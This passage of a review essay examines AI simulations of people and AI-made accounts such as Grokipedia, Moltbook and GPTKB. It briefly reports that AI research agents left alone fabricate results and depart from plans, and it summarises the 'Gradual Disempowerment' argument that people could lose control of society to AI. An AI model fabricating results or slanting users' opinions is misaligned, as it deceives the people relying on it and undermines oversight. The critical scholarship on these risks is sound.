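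Much of the benefit came from a small part of the interview. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, so the model mostly relied on facts about people rather than their way of speaking. It found some answers in the transcript and inferred others, such as that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

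A simulation could exceed the benchmark of 79.5%. Suppose someone would answer yes to a question on 90 days out of 100. That person's answers on two different days would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always says yes would agree with the person 90% of the time. A scaled accuracy of 92% may therefore leave more than 8% to be gained.

Interviews did not improve predictions of participants' choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 when guessing the average choice. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. What people say about themselves may be a poor predictor of what they do with money, or the model may use that information poorly.

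Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before Simile was founded, but made their revisions afterwards. They added their most accurate version, which combines interviews and surveys, after registering their original plan.

### New questions for the same people

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person, built from data about them. The public data set Twin-2K-500 contains answers by more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. Twins built from it predicted withheld answers with 72% accuracy, or 88% relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with their twin's. The average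 correlation was only about 0.2 across 164 outcomes.

The two results are compatible because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 90% of people say yes, a twin that always says yes is right 90% of the time but can't identify who will say no. The new studies were also harder because they used unfamiliar materials. The detailed personal data helped the twins rank people but barely helped them predict anyone's exact answer. Newer models might do better. The same doubt applies to Park and colleagues' survey results, since the answer to one attitude question often helps predict the answer to another.

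In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the same name on what people did in experiments instead of what they said about themselves. They started with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Psych-101, which contains about 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Psych-101 describes each experiment in words, and the researchers trained the model to predict only the participants' responses. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama did, and better than nearly all the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. It also did well on several kinds of experiment missing from its training data.

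Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and most criticism concerns that claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur provides no mechanism of thought, and that the same method could fit any behaviour, including behaviour that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's responses is not evidence that a model thinks as they do.

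These objections matter even though a depiction can be accurate without explaining anything, because a model with the wrong mechanism can fail when conditions change. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat a list of 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. Centaur is good evidence that records of human choices improve predictions of human choices, but weaker evidence that they do so in situations unlike those in the records.

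### Replacing interviews with other data

Interviews are expensive and intrusive, so some researchers have tried to do without them. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that uses no interviews or individual records and can run on a laptop. It predicts how a group's answers divide between the options. The prediction's error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result.

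The simulation's error was 4.5% on withheld questions from families of surveys it had trained on, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model using demographics and 5.6% for giving every group the national figure. These improvements are only about one percentage point or less. On new questions its error was 4.7%, worse than the 3.7% and 3.3% of two general Claude models that received a few examples. The simulation needs no interviews because it was trained on surveys that other people had already answered.

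Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, trained a small model on prices from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The model had to predict which groups of traders would react to a piece of news, how they would respond to one another and where the price would go. It then predicted fairly well how individuals would reply or rate things, without having trained on individuals' answers. But it still received each person's profile or past messages for each prediction, and the prices record what thousands of people did.

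The model behind the demographics-only simulation in Park and colleagues' study was also trained on human writing. The nine-point gain therefore measures how much an interview adds to that training, not how well a model would do without human writing or interviews.

### Known distortions

Simulated people are too alike. In Park and colleagues' simulations, the spread of answers was 70% of the real spread with demographics alone and 87% with interviews and surveys together. The simulated people were also too consistent, with fewer unexpected combinations of views than real people have. The average strength of the correlation between two attitudes was 0.36 with demographics and 0.21 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.12 among the participants.

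Simulations also exaggerate the effects of experiments. Across the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times too large when the simulations used demographics and 4.9 times too large when they used interviews and surveys. The simulations ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments are very few. Exaggerated effects can mislead anyone planning a study, because the number of participants needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect. A researcher who relied on an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that simulated answers can look realistic even when the effects are wrong.

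The lack of variety in simulated answers particularly affects minorities. *Position* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Angelina Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 used greetings like "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey, friend!" when answering as a white man, reducing a varied group to one stereotype. More information about individuals helps, but unevenly. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 7.9 points with demographics to 5.2 with interviews and surveys, which equals the gap in people's own consistency. Interviews alone slightly widened the gap between racial groups.

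Simulated societies can also be more pleasant and prosperous than real ones. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models invent characters and hold group chats. They compared the characters' jobs with International Labour Organization estimates and with how often books mention each type of job.

| Type of work | World employment, 2023 | Characters the models invented | Mentions of jobs in books |
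|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Farming, fishing and elementary work | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |

The models produced populations that resembled those in books far more than the real one. Asking a model to invent characters may not prompt it to reproduce the real workforce, so a different request might give better proportions. But a researcher who lets a model populate a simulated town will get too few labourers unless the instructions include real employment figures.

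The simulated chats were more positive and repetitive than human ones, and the first topic dominated them for longer. Bian and colleagues partly attribute the positivity to the ratings developers use in training, which favour positive answers. The human chats in their comparison were between paid strangers, who were probably more polite than friends or rivals would be, so the true gap in positivity could be wider.

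Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues point out in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2026) that English-language and Western material dominates training data. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues measured the effect by giving ChatGPT an international survey of values. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less ChatGPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70). Better models may have narrowed this difference. Park and colleagues' study can't show whether interviews would also narrow it, because all its participants were English-speaking Americans.

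### From believable individuals to a society

A simulation can predict most individuals correctly and still misrepresent the society they form. Suppose 52 of 100 residents support a plan to reopen the river town's mill, and a simulation gets 90 of the 100 right. If it mistakes five supporters for opponents and five opponents for supporters, it still gives 52% support. If it mistakes ten opponents for supporters, it gives 62%. Simulating more residents would not help, because an error they share doesn't average out. *S²-MAS* (2026), which offers 500 million simulated personas, uses real survey data to keep its population's characteristics in line with those of actual households.

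Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that researchers often treat believable conversation as proof of a realistic society. People also respond to rules, prices, and what they happen to see, so the same population could behave quite differently under another voting system or another algorithm for ranking social media posts. In a simulation made up only of conversations, a researcher testing a new ranking algorithm would have to describe it to the simulated people in words, whereas a real algorithm changes which posts people see. Li and Tao's warning also applies to striking demonstrations such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

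They also criticise researchers for presenting a few good transcripts without showing how much results vary when they rerun the simulation or change the wording. This variation could easily look like the effect of a policy. Suppose support for the mill is 55% in one run and 61% in another with a subsidy added. If repeated runs without the subsidy range from 50% to 62%, the comparison doesn't show that the subsidy had any effect.

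*Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) reports that in long simulations the residents gradually lose their original characters and may begin to behave alike. This resembles model collapse, although it happens without retraining. The paper also warns that a simulation of a real event may only repeat what the model learned about that event in training.

SocioVerse2 is an attempt to deal with several of these problems. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, describe a simulation with two equations:

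B = f(P, E)

E(t + 1) = g(E(t), B(t))

The system models behaviour as B = f(P, E), where P is the population, E is its environment, and f is the rule or model that turns them into behaviour, B. That behaviour then changes the environment for the next step. Researchers can alter E halfway through a run, for example by introducing a tax, and compare the result with an otherwise identical run. The system draws on five collections of personas and 21 sources of real-world information, and is designed to withhold anything published after the date it is simulating.

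Zhang and colleagues check their simulation against official and other real-world statistics, which is a much better test than asking whether a simulated town seems lifelike. They use census data to study segregation in Chicago, simulated households to estimate an index of consumer confidence, and simulated firms to estimate the purchasing managers' index, a monthly measure of business activity. These estimates are for dates after the model's training data end, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

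Economic indices often change little from one month to the next, so a simulation has to beat a forecast that simply repeats last month's value. Because an index summarises a whole population, a simulation could also match it while getting individual households wrong. In every case study, Zhang and colleagues replaced components after inspecting results and decided which version to report, which makes it easier to find a version that fits by chance. Their system therefore depends on human selection as well as human data. They defend this involvement by citing evidence that AI research agents left alone fabricate results and depart from their plans.

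### The case for limited uses

Most defenders of simulated people stop well short of claiming that they can replace real ones. Taillandier and colleagues rank uses by how much accuracy each requires. They consider simulations valuable in games and training exercises, where the aim is a convincing character, and defensible for suggesting hypotheses if the patterns hold when the wording and model change. For explaining the causes of social change, they want language models used inside conventional simulations with explicit rules. They reject using language models alone for precise forecasts, such as the result of an election.

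Simulations are useful for suggesting hypotheses because mistakes at that stage do little harm. Suppose a charity has 20 versions of an appeal and can afford to test three. A simulation that ranks the versions roughly correctly makes it more likely that the three include the best one, even if it exaggerates every effect. The charity still learns from real donors which version works.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose this kind of screening in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. On studies excluded from its training data, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than the original model's and 13% better than GPT-4o's. As with Centaur, the improvement came from records of human behaviour.

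Simulated experiments can also be automated from start to finish. *Automated Social Science* (2024) describes a system that uses language models to propose hypotheses, design experiments and act as the participants, and says it can simulate the whole process "without human input at any step". That fairly describes a single run, but the paper attributes the method's promise to the information about people that models absorb from an enormous body of human text. Its results show how language models behave when they play people, and somebody still has to test real people to learn whether they behave the same way.

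### What a fair test would be

A language model's high score on old experiments may partly reflect memorization. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that a model predicted the results of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but was less accurate on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, which could easily have been in the model's training data.

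Testing models on unpublished results avoids that problem. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for studies that could not have been in the training data. This is the strongest evidence that simulations can predict something new about people. But the participants were Americans, whom models represent more accurately than almost anyone else, and the correlation can be high even when every predicted effect is too large.

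A full test would combine unpublished results with a group that is absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. The group could be speakers of a language with little written material, though developers would have to open their training data for anyone to be sure. The researchers would publish the simulation's predictions before interviewing anybody, and would not adjust the system afterwards. They would run it with no information about the group, then with census figures, then with interviews of some members, and score each version on how well it predicts other members' answers. These other members would answer twice, as in Park and colleagues' study, to show how consistent they are.

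The simulation should also have to beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that the group will answer as its neighbours do. This test matters most on questions where the group and its neighbours differ. If 70% of both would accept an arranged marriage, a model that has data only on the neighbours will look accurate. If only 40% of the group would accept one, the same model will probably still predict about 70%. A simulation that repeatedly came close to 40% without any interviews would be remarkable. Researchers would then have to find out whether it had inferred the difference from the census figures or had some record of the group in its training data after all.

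## AI-made accounts of the human world now in circulation

Several AI-made accounts of people are already in public use, including an encyclopedia, a social network and databases with millions of statements. All of them depend on some of the five kinds of human input, though some creators present theirs as the work of machines alone.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too liberal. A language model, Grok, writes the articles. Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", as Adair recounts in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026).

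For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all of the 885,000 articles available at Grokipedia's launch, 56% of which carried a notice crediting Wikipedia. To compare the two sites, they split the articles into short passages and used software to convert each passage into numbers representing its meaning. On a scale where identical passages score 1, articles with the notice averaged 0.90 against their Wikipedia counterparts, and articles without it averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text, including one about an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996". Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a sister organisation of Wikipedia, but he and Mantzarlis published their data, so anyone can check the result.

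There is no evidence that people at xAI edit articles before release, but Wikipedia's volunteers had already edited much of the text. Readers also influenced the choice of topics, since the topics covered at launch accounted for about 69% of English Wikipedia's page views.

Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia. But its articles are so much longer that it has fewer references per 1,000 words, according to a comparison of 17,790 pairs of articles reported in Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one website on Wikipedia's blacklist, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's editors wrote that list, so the test favours Wikipedia. Outside ratings of websites gave a similar result, though most of the sources had no rating.

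More sources did not make the articles accurate. Adair, a journalist, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. Another Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. One person's entry is a tiny sample, but few people could check it as well as its subject. *LLMpedia* (2026) compares Grokipedia with an encyclopedia that researchers generated from a model's memory. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, but its share of false claims was more than twice that of the generated encyclopedia. The same researchers made this comparison, so it needs independent confirmation.

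Research on Grokipedia's politics suggests something more complicated than a general shift to the right. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on the two sites. A classifier estimated, for each sentence, the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that its author supported liberals. The average difference between the two is the article's "lean". For politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers also had a score based on votes, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Grokipedia's lean differed from Wikipedia's by roughly

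0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The shift was zero at a score of about −0.3, so biographies of typical Democrats barely moved. Those of more liberal politicians moved left, and those of Republicans moved right (by 0.18 at a score of 0.5). Lean rose about twice as steeply with voting record as it did on Wikipedia.

The classifier can't reliably distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who describes them at length. The steeper slope also appeared in pairs of articles of similar length, which makes extra detail a less likely explanation. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that Grokipedia largely keeps Wikipedia's narrative structure but uses more moralising language and emphasises conflict more. These findings don't show whether the slant comes from Grok's training, its sources or xAI's instructions. Koch and Posztos found no extra shift for Republicans whose races Musk's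 political committee had spent money on, but their sample included only 27 such Republicans.

Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, and Grok accepts or rejects them. By early 2026, Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions itself, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no decisions on edits after 24 April and 13,002 suggestions waiting. The article on SpaceX still omitted the company's June stock market listing, although several readers had pointed it out. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September, which means the encyclopedia's roughly six million articles had gone five months without updates.

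### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote through a software interface, and people can read the discussions. By the end of March the site reported about 2.4 million posts and 14 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026).

The agents often wrote about people as their owners. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the first three and a half days, notes how often they used the phrase "my human". One agent's profile, quoted in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), read "I make decisions my human regrets." The best-connected agent described itself as a magazine about the fashion, music and art of "cool humans". Agents also wrote a lot about their own identity, sometimes with apparent distress. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) links common themes to the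 design of OpenClaw, the software that runs most of the agents, and suggests that the distress comes from language learned entirely from human experience. For example, an agent describing the loss of its memory has mainly human accounts of forgetting and death to draw on.

Some researchers took Moltbook's description of itself at face value. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) says that no human users take part. But the site did not check this, and agents did not have to name an owner. An owner could tell an agent what to post, or use the agent's account to post directly.

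*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents running on their own from those with human involvement. An agent running on a schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, and a person who steps in makes them irregular. The paper measures this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, so an agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. Posts about machines becoming conscious, which made international news, came from agents that showed clear signs of human involvement. Agents that seemed to run by themselves rarely replied to one another, with reciprocity 23 times lower than in human social networks.

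The timing of posts is an imperfect guide to whether a person was involved. A person can schedule posts they wrote, and an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons. Even perfectly regular posting doesn't rule out human direction. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. No person typed those posts, but someone may well have written the agent's instructions.

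### Databases drawn from a model's memory

GPTKB comes closer to an account that a machine produces by itself. It is a database of short statements, such as "Vienna, area, 414.87 km²", that researchers extracted from a language model without letting it look anything up. For version 1.5, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the people and things named in its answers, and so on for ten rounds. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports that this produced 100 million statements about 6.1 million subjects for $14,136.

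About 75% of the statements were correct. A manual check of 100 found 14% wrong, and an automated check of 1,000 found 19.5% wrong. The rest were impossible to judge, mostly because parts of them made no sense. Errors can look exactly like facts. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which describes the original database, gives an example in which most statements about the cartoonist Jorge Cham were right but his spouse was invented.

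GPTKB 2.0 is smaller, with 38 million statements, and separates subjects that share a name. People who checked 200 statements against the web judged 94.5% true and 2% false, according to *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026). An automated check of 1,000 statements rated 92.8% true and 0.5% false. At these error rates, between 190,000 and 760,000 of the 38 million statements would be false. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) reports that the share judged true fell to 80% when the automated judge could not see the subject's description.

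The researchers chose the format and starting point, but nobody gave the model documents to consult or approved individual statements. GPTKB is therefore good evidence that a model can produce a large and mostly accurate description of the world without consulting records, though it had learned the facts from human writing. The accuracy figures don't measure how much is missing, including everything that happened after training.

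### A picture with no human author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, his application described the work as "Created autonomously by machine".

The US Copyright Office refused Thaler's application. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Copyright Act requires a work to be authored in the first instance by a human being. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, without giving reasons. Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI’s Authorship Question* notes that the denial was not a ruling on the merits, and Morgan Lewis (2026) adds that the Court could still consider the question in a future case.

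*Thaler v. Perlmutter* decided who can be an author under American law. The courts did not need to test Thaler's account that the machine worked alone, because he lost even if it was true. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* said that Thaler had given the system prompts and had not altered the result, but the corresponding sentence in the firm's updated article leaves out the prompts. The appeals court declined to consider Thaler's alternative argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had not raised it in time.

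The case therefore left open how much a person must contribute to a picture made with AI. The Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone generally give people too little control over the result to make them its authors, but that people can claim copyright in their own selection, arrangement or changes. That standard is much narrower than the five kinds of human input, so a picture with no human author in law can still depend on a million photographs taken by people.

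| | Training data | Recorded observation | Prompt or goal | Feedback and selection | Editing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia | Human writing | Through Wikipedia and other sources | xAI's instructions | Readers' suggestions; popularity of topics | None known, but volunteers edited the Wikipedia text |
| Moltbook | Human writing | Whatever owners let agents see | Owners' instructions, sometimes for single posts | Ratings used to train the models | Possible, but unverified |
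| GPTKB | Human writing, its only source of facts | Only as the training text reports it | Researchers' questions and starting point | Ratings used to train the model | None for individual statements |
| *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* | Not tested in court | Not tested in court | Accounts differ | Not tested in court | None reported |

### How much of the web AI writes

The creators of these accounts say that AI wrote them, but most AI text online carries no label. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses 5.1 million web pages saved between 2019 and 2026 to estimate how much there is. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and the share was growing by about eight percentage points a year. The share was higher on English pages (33%) than on pages without any English (17%), and higher on .com sites (29.5%)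 than on American government sites (5.8%).

The figure includes pages that a person wrote and had AI revise, so it is not the share of the web that machines write alone. It also counts pages regardless of how many people read them. Among the few hundred websites that other important sites link to most, the share was 11.6%, compared with 27.5% among the least connected. The share was lower still in newspapers. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American articles that found AI use in about 9% in the summer of 2025.

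They used two detectors. One is a language model trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. The other, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. It adjusts for subjects that make any text hard to predict.

Both make mistakes. The first wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages saved before 2022, when almost no AI text was online, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It caught only about 72% of wholly AI-written English text in the test collections, and 36% of such text in other languages. A simple way to correct for such errors is

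true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

where f is the rate of false alarms and s is the share of AI text that the detector catches. If the detector flagged 20.8% of English pages, the true share would be (0.208 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or 24%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version that lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. The weakest part of their estimate is for other languages, because the labelled examples cover few of them and come from models of 2023.

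A correction that works for millions of pages can't show who wrote a particular page. With these error rates and a true share of 24%, about one in six flagged pages would be entirely human-written. If the true share were 5.8%, as on government sites, half would be. The commercial detector Pangram 4 raises far fewer false alarms, flagging only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, but it missed 29% of the AI text in other languages. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. In such a case, a detector's result is a reason to ask questions, such as whether earlier drafts exist, but it doesn't prove that the author used AI.

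### Effects on variety, opinion and speech

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested whether AI narrows the range of stories people write. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more novel and better written, especially those by less creative writers. But the stories with AI ideas were also more alike than the ones people wrote unaided.

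The loss of variety depends on the model and how people use it. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model adjusted using human ratings, but not with an unadjusted one. The similarity came from the model's text, while the writers' own sentences stayed as varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people to suggest unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier ideas, some of them from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied, though no more creative. AI seems to reduce variety when many people adopt its wording or start from its suggestions, but it can add variety when its ideas are mixed with other people's.

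Some groups may lose more of their own style than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 Indians and Americans to write about subjects such as food and festivals. AI suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. This resembles the bias towards Western answers in simulated respondents, but it affects what real people write.

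AI suggestions can also change opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced what they wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards. A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found that most participants did not notice the bias, and that warning them about it did not reduce the effect. The surveys came straight after the writing, so they don't show whether the change lasted. The researchers also slanted the assistants on purpose, so the experiments are better evidence of what a company could do than of what ordinary chatbots do now.

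For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Hiromu Yakura and colleagues transcribed about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube. After ChatGPT appeared, speakers began to use words it favours, such as "delve", more often than expected from earlier trends. Some of them may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had edited, so the researchers later added podcast conversations and found a similar rise. This makes it more likely that speakers were imitating ChatGPT, although fashions in vocabulary also spread without AI. The recordings can't show whether people's ideas changed along with their words.

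### Culture made by and for machines

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that such effects could go much further, and that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, and create and pass on ideas. If AI did these things instead, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want.

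One argument treats culture as a process of selection. People repeat some songs, stories and beliefs and forget others. Harmful ideas can spread this way, but an idea that destroys or repels everyone who holds it runs out of people to pass it on. This limit weakens if machines write, recommend and read most material, because an idea can then spread by suiting machines.

A small example shows how that could happen. Let w be the share of decisions to pass something on that people make, with machines making the rest. A story spreads at the rate

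w × (rate at which people share it) + (1 − w) × (rate at which machines share it)

Suppose people share story A 60% of the time and story B 20% of the time, while machines share A 20% of the time and B 50%. If people make 80% of the sharing decisions, A is shared twice as often as B (52% against 26%). If people make only 20% of them, B is shared more often (44% against 28%), although people's tastes have not changed.

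Machines already pass material to each other. DiResta and Robertson report that ChatGPT, Google's AI search and similar systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. But these systems had cited Wikipedia about 25 million times, and most of those answers were presumably for people. Moltbook looks more like a machine culture, but people probably contributed much to its most famous posts, and the agents working alone hardly conversed. It is plausible that a machine culture could form through such exchanges, but neither case shows one that has drifted away from human interests.

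One objection is that people still own the machines and pay for what they produce, so a music service that played songs only machines rated highly would lose its subscribers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the economy, the state and culture affect one another, so if AI takes over most paid work and people's share of income falls, their choices as customers count for less. This answer depends on ownership and taxation, because people who lose their wages could still receive dividends or benefits.

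Another objection is that AI systems that reliably did what their users wanted could help people resist the drift, for instance by filtering out manipulative material. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each person or company may still gain from delegating more to AI, even if everyone would be better off had they all held back. Pollution and arms races pose the same problem, and governments have sometimes solved it. It is also not clear that drift must be bad. Culture has always changed in ways that earlier generations disliked, so a critic can fairly ask how to tell harmful drift from ordinary change. The risk is real, but the argument includes no estimate of how fast culture would drift or how much machine participation it would take for people to lose their influence.

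### When a depiction changes what it depicts

Unlike a weather forecast, a description of a town can affect what it describes. Juan Perdomo and colleagues call this performative prediction in their 2020 paper of that name. When people act on a model's predictions, they change the data its makers will later use to test and retrain it.

Take the river town with the closed mill, and suppose that investors read its machine-written portrait. Let d be the percentage of shops that this year's portrait describes as empty, and let the percentage that are really empty next year be

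8 + 0.6 × d

The town is stable when 20% of its shops are empty, because a portrait that shows 20% leads to 20% again the next year. If the model mistakenly writes 40%, investors stay away, and next year 32% of the shops are empty. If later portraits are accurate, the figure falls to about 27% and then 24%, so the error fades, but only after several bad years. If investors reacted more strongly, so that next year's percentage equalled the figure in the portrait, it would stay at 40% even if later portraits were accurate. A researcher who checked the original portrait a year later would find it accurate, although it was false when the company published it.

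Something similar can happen when people use a model to decide where to look. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled a city that sends patrols to neighbourhoods in proportion to the crimes on record there. Patrols find crimes only where they go, and each crime they find adds to the record. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime than another, the city eventually sends nearly every patrol there. The other neighbourhood then appears in the data to have almost no crime.

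Language models also create loops in which AI output becomes source material for later output. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited 1,050 public conversations with Grok. In one, a user asked the chatbot to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, and a claim from the answer ended up in his Grokipedia entry. Text on the web, including AI output, also becomes training data for later models, which can contribute to model collapse if developers don't keep enough human material. Another loop runs through people's decisions. When people act on an AI's account, they change what there is to record, so later accounts can be distorted even if every model trains on fresh records.

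Ensign and colleagues found that police could correct their model by giving less weight to crimes found in places where it had sent many patrols. A lender that relied on the portraits of the town could ignore them for one in 20 applications, chosen at random. If the businesses approved this way did as well as those in towns with better portraits, the lender would learn that the portraits were causing part of the decline they described.
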